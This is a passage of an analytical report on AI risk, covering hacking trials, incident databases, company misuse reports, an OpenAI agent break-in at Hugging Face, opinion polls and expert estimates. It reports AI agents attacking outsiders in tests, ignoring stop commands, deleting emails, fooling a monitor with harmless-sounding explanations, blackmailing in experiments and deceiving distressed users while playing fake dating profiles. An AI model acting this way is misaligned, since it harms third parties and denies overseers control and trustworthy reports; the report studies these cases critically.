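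On misuse, the laboratory trial is evidence that a beginner in 2025 needed more than a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the volunteers started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. Results about AI behaviour go out of date just as fast, and newer models can behave better or worse. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while OpenAI's models got worse in the same period.

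Artificial tests can exaggerate or understate the danger. Turning off safeguards and setting impossible tasks probably raises the figures, while short runs and models that recognise a test lower them. The July incident is valuable because it involved the real internet and a real maintainer, but it was a test with the safeguards off, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside such tests.

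### When one safeguard fails

The filters that the institute turned off block hacking whether a criminal asked for it or the agent thought of it. Suppose that people make *m* harmful attempts and agents make *a* attempts that nobody asked for, and that a filter stops a share *f* of each. The number that get through is

(*m* + *a*) × (1 − *f*).

If people make 900 attempts, agents make 100, and a filter stops 99% of each, nine of the people's attempts and one of the agents' get through. If somebody finds a trick that cuts the filter's success rate to 90%, 90 of the people's attempts and 10 of the agents' get through. Both dangers grow tenfold, whatever the mix of people and agents.

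Monitoring can fail in the same way. Companies use AI to look for signs of trouble in what their agents write. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the agent had reasoned its way to a harmless-sounding explanation for its actions. A monitor that accepts an agent's claim that a target is only part of an exercise may well accept the same claim from a criminal, so it would do better to check who owns the target.

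The overlap is not complete, however. All eight models in the simulated challenges ran with their hacking filters off, yet their attack rates ranged from 0 to 60%. Removing a filter exposes any tendency to attack that training has left in a model, but does not create one. The tests found almost no such tendency in Opus 5.5. Removing the filter always makes misuse easier, because a criminal already intends to attack, but it makes unprompted attacks more likely only if the model is inclined to make them. Better training could reduce *a* to almost nothing without changing *m*.

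The safeguard that worked in July was a person who read the proposed code and rejected it. That decision did not depend on whether a human or an AI agent had written the code. AISI notes that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Reviewers who have to read far more code, some of it from agents that can invent many fake supporters, will miss more attacks by both humans and AI agents.

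## Recorded incidents and misuse of deployed AI

Experiments show what AI and its users can do under conditions researchers choose. To find out what causes harm in ordinary use, people have to collect cases afterwards, mainly from news stories, court papers and AI companies' own accounts of misuse. These collections have no comparison group, and no one knows how many cases they miss.

### What incident collections count

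The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports of harm or near harm from deployed AI. Anyone can submit a report. The database's examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that caused the arrest of an innocent person. Its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Either wider use of AI or more press coverage would explain this growth.

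Editors also affect the numbers by deciding where to look. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo prompted him to work backwards through the local news. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Of these, 25 were about political influence, and 14 of those 25 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Atherton's roundup for the three months to January listed 108 new incidents, but some of the later 148 happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

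Each incident also counts once, however serious it is. In one of the 148, scammers used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for vet's fees. In another, an AI targeting system reportedly played a part in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses news articles to count AI incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could cause harm. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total. The OECD list includes some speeches, such as a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI.

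The OECD monitor uses AI to write its explanations of why an event qualifies, and some are doubtful. In one case, fraudsters persuaded a woman to invest with talk of gains from an "AI-supported system". According to the explanation, the use of AI was directly linked to her loss, but it is unclear whether AI helped to deceive her or was only what the fraudsters pretended to be selling.

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 risks that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Its totals therefore measure what experts have written about rather than recorded events, and a danger can appear there many times without ever having hurt anyone.

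### Human or AI, intended or unintended

The Repository is useful here mainly for how it classifies causes. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, coders answer three questions about each risk:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that caused it?
- Intent: was it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
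- Timing: did it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

MIT researchers have applied the same scheme to real events from the AI Incident Database. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of the incidents as intentional. Of the 426 incidents in the category for malicious actors, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved in that category was making deepfake videos.

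AI did not necessarily act alone in the other half, since many unintended harms involve a careless person, such as a lawyer who files a brief without checking the court cases that a chatbot invented. Atherton's 148 incidents include 19 failures in legal papers, journalism and other formal documents.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to code, because the scheme defines intent relative to a goal but doesn't specify whose. In the UK institute's hacking test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project because that would help it finish its task. The attack was an expected outcome given the agent's goal, so a coder could choose "AI, intentional". The institute's staff had neither wanted nor expected it, so another coder could choose "human, unintentional" and point to the missing instructions. Both labels would be accurate, but a table of totals would count the same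 event under a different cause and a different intent depending on the coder.

### Misuse that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of AI misuse. In November 2025 it disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had AI carry out attacks largely autonomously. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company's September 2026 report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025, found that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI directed or carried out the work, while people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

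One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it went undetected. Security companies used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, because people then had to build new ones.

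The report also describes a case of misuse without hacking, in which a single customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for a surveillance system. Mali's state intelligence service could use the system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the customer's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on people. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not shut down the system, which runs on local computers with other AI models.

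In another case, a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote the messages for about 4,700 fake profiles in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Agents in the hacking experiments similarly called an attack harmful and went ahead with it.

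Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI helped the attackers, but unlike the researchers who ran the biology trials, it has no comparison group. Its estimates are the judgments of investigators who saw only what the attackers did with AI. It also chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. The cases are good evidence that people misuse AI in these ways, but not of how often they do.

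### Five biology cases and a dispute about intent

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Three involved dangerous viruses, including bird flu, and two involved toxins and venoms. The scientists bypassed controls that block Claude in their countries, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the work vague. But Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and it withholds their names and countries.

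Anthropic calls these cases misuse, and they did break its rules, but nobody has shown that they were misuse in the sense of intentional harm. Martin therefore claims more than the evidence supports by citing them as an example of misuse by bad human actors.

Experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called them "chilling" (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz was more cautious. He said that all the pathogens in the report already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). One case had a link to a military institute, but that doesn't prove much either, since the American military also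 studies diseases that could infect its troops.

The secrecy is more worrying. Koblentz accepts that it can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also be a sign of ambitious scientists who want the best tools. To tell the difference, he would look at the scientists' publications, their funding and whether their country has an active weapons programme. Conversations with a chatbot contain little of this information, so his caution seems justified.

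An honest scientist's intentions might not show whether her work will be misused. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work, while others intended to make weapons. A company that reads such a scientist's messages may find no harmful intent even though her director intends harm.

Claude's effect on the research is also uncertain. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company describes their help as mainly clerical. In the military institute case, the filters blocked the requests, and the platform the scientists used then began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models from other companies. By contrast, a newer Claude model took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.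 In each case, the research would probably have continued without Claude, though perhaps more slowly. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

### When the answer is "both"

A single label such as "human" or "AI" leaves out most of this. Three questions are more informative: who intended the harm, whether it would have happened without the AI, and whether it would have happened without the people. The table gives answers for five cases. The trading bot case comes from the AI Incident Database.

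| Case | Who intended the harm? | Without the AI? | Without the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | The spies | Yes, but more slowly | No |
| Deceptive dating apps | The studio | Yes, on a smaller scale | No |
| Trading bot that a user reportedly tricked into sending $200,000 in tokens | The user | No | No |
| Biological research | Unknown, and there is no known harm so far | The research would probably have continued | No |
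| Hugging Face break-in | No person, as far as anyone has shown | No | No |

If the last two answers are both "no", removing either the AI or the people would have prevented the harm. In the trading bot case, for example, the user wanted the money, but he could take it this way only because somebody had connected an AI that was easy to trick to a wallet.

The dating apps show why it makes no sense to divide causes into shares that add up to 100%. If the studio could have reached 2,500 people in those two weeks with human staff alone, Claude would account for 22,500 of the 25,000, or 90%. But without the studio the apps would have reached nobody, so its people account for 100%. The total is 190% because most of the harm needed both. A government can therefore reduce such fraud by prosecuting studios or by making AI harder to misuse, whichever works better for the money.

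Several writers object to calling the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 "rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the AI had done what someone asked and had cheated to do it. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that treating the agents' autonomy as the cause obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

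In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) conclude that an incident at OpenAI was a failure of ordinary safeguards, for which investigators should hold the company accountable, and that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet in forbidden ways, but the company did not shut the research models down until 23 July. In between, monitoring tools raised further alarms, and OpenAI at one point resumed the work after a partial fix.

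The dates are strong evidence that people could have prevented the break-in. They also suggest that OpenAI did not lose control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because it regained control once it decided to. However, it found one last model still running on 29 July.

But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they treat the agents' behaviour as simply the result of human decisions. People make every decision about training, yet often can't predict what it will produce. In the simulated hacking challenges, some models often attacked outsiders and others never did, although all had the same opportunities. An investigator would need to examine both the models, to find that difference, and management, to find the eight weeks of warnings.

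### The outages of November 2026

People can also blame AI for harm it had no known part in. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists several failures within one week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble in the days that followed.

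Some coverage connected the outages with AI straight away. On 18 November, The Week published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), a title that presupposes AI's role. Two days later, TechRadar published *Plan for more disruption, not less* (Nield, 2026), with an alternative headline ruling out AI cyberattacks as the cause.

The available evidence supports the second headline. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Outsiders cannot check these statements, and Microsoft did not explain what its fix was for. But a cluster of failures in one week is not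 enough evidence to claim that AI caused them.

AI was indirectly connected to one incident, at the NSA. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

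Nobody intended that outage, and it would not have happened the same way if people had not installed the updates. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden longer and the NSA might have had less disruption in November, but attackers might also have found the flaws first. AI therefore helped cause the outage and may also have prevented something worse.

The hurry to install patches is itself a structural risk. Google reports that attackers use AI to work out which flaws new patches repair and to attack organisations that have not yet installed them. An organisation that tests a patch for a month is exposed to these attacks during that time, but installing it overnight may break the organisation's own systems. Even if every organisation acts sensibly, the result may be more outages. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not yet as good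 at repairing flaws as at exploiting them, which makes the problem worse.

### What the collections leave out

Much of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. They may hide failures to avoid lawsuits, or publish selected successes to look vigilant. Anthropic included some embarrassing details, such as Claude's help with surveillance tools for units linked to Iran's security agencies, but outsiders can't tell what it omitted. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from four accounts, two of them OpenAI's own. An outside investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

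Gounder points out that no American law required Anthropic to look for its biology cases or publish them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. Such reviews would also give outsiders something to compare with the companies' accounts. Victims are another independent source. When agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in October 2026, Epoch AI published its own report.

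Some kinds of harm are also much easier to record than others. A fraud has a victim, a date and a sum of money, and the police may investigate it. If an AI system makes employers slightly less likely to interview older applicants, the people who miss out may never know. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton describes, 27 involved scams and related fraud, and only five involved jobs, prices and profiling, although AI systems used for these purposes can affect millions of people. The gradual concentration of power that Siddarth and colleagues fear might never produce an incident to record.

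These gaps don't all skew the comparison between the dangers of AI and of people in the same direction. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no trace at an AI company, so misuse may be more common than the collections suggest. When an agent exceeds its instructions and nobody notices, that goes unreported too.

In the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nobody has lost control of AI in a way that killed large numbers of people. This is weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of such a disaster had been 1% every year, there would have been a 96% chance of four years without one (0.99^4). At 50% a year, the chance would have been 1 in 16. Four years without a disaster are therefore good evidence against the higher figure, but they barely help to distinguish 1% from one in a million. The risk could also change, because companies are now building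 AI that is more capable than the AI of those years.

Counts of recorded incidents can't show whether loss of control is likely, even when most of the incidents are misuse.

Smaller failures are more informative than the absence of a large one. The AI Incident Database includes a case from February 2026 in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta director who works on AI alignment, despite her commands to stop. Together with the Hugging Face and Trajectory Labs incidents, this is evidence that agents sometimes ignore limits outside simulations. To estimate how often, researchers would need to know how many agents had the same opportunity but followed their instructions. None of the three collections includes that number.

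## Surveys and experiments on what people fear and think inevitable

Most Americans have an opinion about AI, and pollsters asked for it repeatedly in 2026. Their surveys can show whether voters would support restraint and whether they fear people or machines more, but not how often AI agents ignore their limits. Nearly all the surveys covered only the United States.

### How many people want AI slowed down

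Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said too little and 8% too much. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 68% and 8% when the researchers repeated the question in June and July. The small rise could be chance. In the later survey, 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 63% of heavy AI users said too little.

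This question doesn't separate people with very different worries, since someone who wants protection from scams and someone who wants to ban superintelligence would both answer "too little". The researchers also asked about 13 areas that AI might affect, which didn't include loss of control or extinction. Respondents most often expected harm to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%).

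Opinion changed most about new data centres in people's own areas. Opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, far more than sampling error would explain. This opposition could slow AI by limiting computing power, even if residents mainly object to higher electricity bills.

Three other polls asked about the speed of AI development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of a Fox News poll, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The third poll is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

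| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew | February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September | 2,140 adults | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", which may explain why fewer of its respondents chose "about right". All three found that about six in ten people think AI is moving too fast.

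Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

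A 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, found more support for a halt. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On a separate question, 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until there is proof that it is safe and that people can control it.

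The sponsor wants strong regulation and calls the results a "clear mandate", so the wording deserves scrutiny. The pollster briefly described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to people before asking about them, which can influence the answers. The phrase "until it is proven safe" also encourages people to agree, because it makes the alternative sound reckless. But the sponsor's aims can't explain the broad support for regulation. Quinnipiac University, which doesn't campaign for it, found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

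Mentioning China does not seem to change many minds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten favored advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

### Whether people think AI can be stopped

As far as is known, none of these pollsters has asked whether governments could stop AI if they tried. The Future of Life Institute came closest by asking people what they expect to happen. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", but only 5% wanted anyone to develop expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Most people who expect rapid development therefore don't seem to want it.

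They could expect it for two different reasons. Some may think that nobody can stop the technology, which is a claim that it's inevitable. Others may think that governments could stop it but won't, which is a complaint about politicians that many Americans share. In the Fox News poll from January 2026, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%).

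Pollsters could separate these views by asking whether the United States and China could prevent superintelligence if both decided to, and then whether respondents expect them to do so. Anyone who answered "yes" and then "no" would think superintelligence avoidable but expect it anyway. Until pollsters ask both questions, nobody knows how many Americans believe that AI is inevitable.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

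In a Quinnipiac University poll that asked directly whether the technology or its users are the greater concern, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Recent warnings about rogue agents may have raised the share more concerned about autonomous agents.

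A question that makes people choose between the two fears doesn't show how many have both. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 52% named human misuse as the greater worry, and the two figures add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have given both answers. CBS News also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

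A choice between fearing people and fearing machines leaves out structural risk. A company that replaces its staff with software is not trying to harm humanity, and the software is not out of control. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade. Someone who mainly fears unemployment has no good answer to choose, and may have said "people" because a manager will make the decision.

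Other pollsters have blurred the distinction between fear of AI and fear of the people who use it. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. Sixty-three per cent said yes. The weapons example implies a person who wants to misuse AI, but in Anthropic's experiments AI agents resorted to blackmail without being asked to. The 63% therefore doesn't show whether respondents feared the technology or its users.

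### Wording, party and values

Small differences in a question can change poll results more than a year of events. Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. A Quinnipiac University poll found 53%. But Gallup let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac reported no such option and asked about people's day-to-day lives instead of society in general. A journalist could cite Gallup to report that most Americans have mixed feelings, or Quinnipiac to report that most expect harm.

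Party loyalty matters too. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the figure has since risen to 61% for liberals and is 44% for conservatives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%.

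The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those two surveys. Democrats may have reasonably expected the new government to supervise AI badly, and Republicans may have reasonably expected the opposite. But the AI models were the same for everyone, so new evidence about the technology doesn't easily explain the swap. The parties still agree on more than their fears suggest, since 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation.

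O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) found in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* that individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology were also important influences on attitudes to AI. In spring 2021, before ChatGPT, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online computer science master's course, most of whom had worked in technical fields. They assumed in their statistical model that values shape opinions of AI and not the other way round.

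One of their findings helps explain the 2026 polls. People who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but this had little to do with whether they wanted it governed. That fits the heavy users who told the Annenberg researchers that regulation was too weak. It also fits an international Gallup study that Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. People can use a product without trusting those in charge of it.

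Local US politicians' views on AI have shifted faster than most voters'. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, but there was no AI catastrophe. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

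### What experts estimate

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, but it is now dated as a guide to current opinion. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. More recently, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, which the Center for AI Safety reported in its September 2026 newsletter.

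The last column converts each estimate into a yearly chance, on the assumption that the chance stays the same every year.

| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | Chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | 3% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years | 0.05% |
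| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction, within a decade | Above 1% |

Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and the researchers' 5% covers a hundred, so his yearly figure is about 20 times theirs. If his yearly figure held for a century, the chance of extinction would be about 65%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, so he presumably expects most of the danger to come from later ones. Irving's estimate of about 50% is higher than any in the table.

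Averages can also mislead. On the question about the next 100 years, the researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was about 14% because a minority gave very high figures. The problem is worse when combining the extremes. The ordinary average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and Irving's 50% is about 25%, while the geometric average, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is about 4%. The data give no basis for choosing between them.

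How a question is framed also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

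Survey answers also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, compares the views of its own staff with those of the American public, both polled that August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. The staff see unreleased models and know the research plans, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also chose to work at a company whose future depends on rapid progress, and people who doubt that progress are less likely to apply.

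A Future of Life Institute poll from a year earlier also casts doubt on the public's figure. In that poll, 49% of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, or by 2030. A superhuman AI could surely make a Nobel-level discovery, so the later figure should have been at least as high unless people had become more sceptical. More likely, many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording of the question.

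Outside specialists expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do, although they were asked about a more demanding milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that such AI will arrive this century, so they are not evidence that it is inevitable.

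Nobody can check these forecasts against past cases, and argument doesn't seem to bring the two sides closer together. During the 2022 tournament, the specialists and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade each other, yet they ended almost as far apart as they began. If they disagreed because one side had missed a few facts, the exchange should have narrowed the gap.

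Expert estimates are therefore poor measurements of the risk, but they do show that some people who know a lot about AI are seriously concerned. Even the superforecasters, the most sceptical group here, gave a figure that comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, though it may include extinction that people cause deliberately with AI. That is 400 times the rate at which loss of control matched the danger from misuse in the earlier example of expected deaths. Anyone who puts the risk below that rate, 1 in 8 million a year, disagrees with even the superforecasters.

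### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of AI companies often say that warnings about extinction distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

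This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether discussion of extinction displaces other subjects in legislatures, which have limited time, or in newspapers, which have limited space. Nobody has tested that experimentally, and it would be hard to do.

Messages can change opinions about AI in other ways. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short positive text about how AI could save energy in buildings, a short negative text comparing AI's energy use with that of whole countries, or no text. Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100.

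The texts had a large effect on beliefs about AI's environmental impact. People who read no text rated it 8.5 on average, which is slightly positive. The positive text raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Support for regulating AI companies' environmental impact moved much less. It averaged 41.7 without any text, and the negative text raised it by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract lists this drop among the findings, but it was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). Brodeur and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. That choice is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but an ordinary two-sided test would double both p-values and put the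 negative text's effect just outside the 5% level too (p = 0.054).

This experiment gives little reason to think that positive publicity will turn the public against regulation. Even people who read the positive text supported regulation by about 37 points on average. The negative text was only about energy, but it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. A frightening story about one kind of harm may make people warier of AI in general, which would help to explain why polls taken after a summer of rogue agents found so much concern about other issues. However, the two texts differed in scope, since the negative one dealt with AI broadly and the positive one with a narrow use.

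### Accepting what seems certain

People who are told often enough that AI is inevitable might come to like it, or at least stop objecting. Psychologists have found a similar effect with other topics. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election, varying how likely a victory by George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed. When a candidate's victory seemed more likely, both Democrats and Republicans found it more desirable, even if he was not their own candidate. People with no party loyalty did not. A second study, in which students read about likely or unlikely changes in tuition fees, had similar results. People apparently begin to see a likely outcome as more desirable before it happens, but only if they care about it.

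*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) examined people's responses to real changes. San Franciscans were more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles once it took effect than they had been just before. Americans viewed Donald Trump more positively in the days after his first inauguration than in the days before. After Ontario's ban on smoking in certain public places took effect, smokers recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier. People already knew these changes were coming, so that knowledge alone does not explain the shifts; acceptance grew further when the changes became part of daily life.

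Because of that distinction, an AI system that has already replaced the receptionist at their doctor's surgery might do more to win people over than a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2035. If so, companies would gain more acceptance by deploying AI quickly than by merely saying it is coming.

People may also need to see an outcome as completely certain before they accept it. In an earlier experiment, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that lower speed limits would definitely come into force and told others that they probably would. The first group became more favourable to the limits, while the second, who could still hope to escape them, became more hostile. If the same holds for AI, people told that superintelligence is certain would become resigned to it, while people told that it is very likely unless somebody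 stops it would fight it. An executive who overstates the odds but suggests that superintelligence could still be stopped might then create the opposition he wanted to avoid.

All of this is extrapolation, because no published experiment appears to have varied how inevitable AI seems and then measured whether people accept it. Psychologists have also studied much milder subjects, such as fees, bottles and presidents, which are temporary and which people can expect to live through. It is not obvious that anyone would rationalise a technology they thought might kill their children.

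The polls weakly suggest that Americans have not so far come to accept what they expect. In 2025, about half expected a fast race with few safeguards and hardly any wanted one, and resistance to data centres grew quickly in 2026. But the polls can't show what the same people would have thought if they had believed the race was avoidable. They might have been even angrier. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving random groups an article saying that superintelligence is certain, probable or preventable, then asking how desirable it is and whether governments should restrict it.

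### What opinion can show

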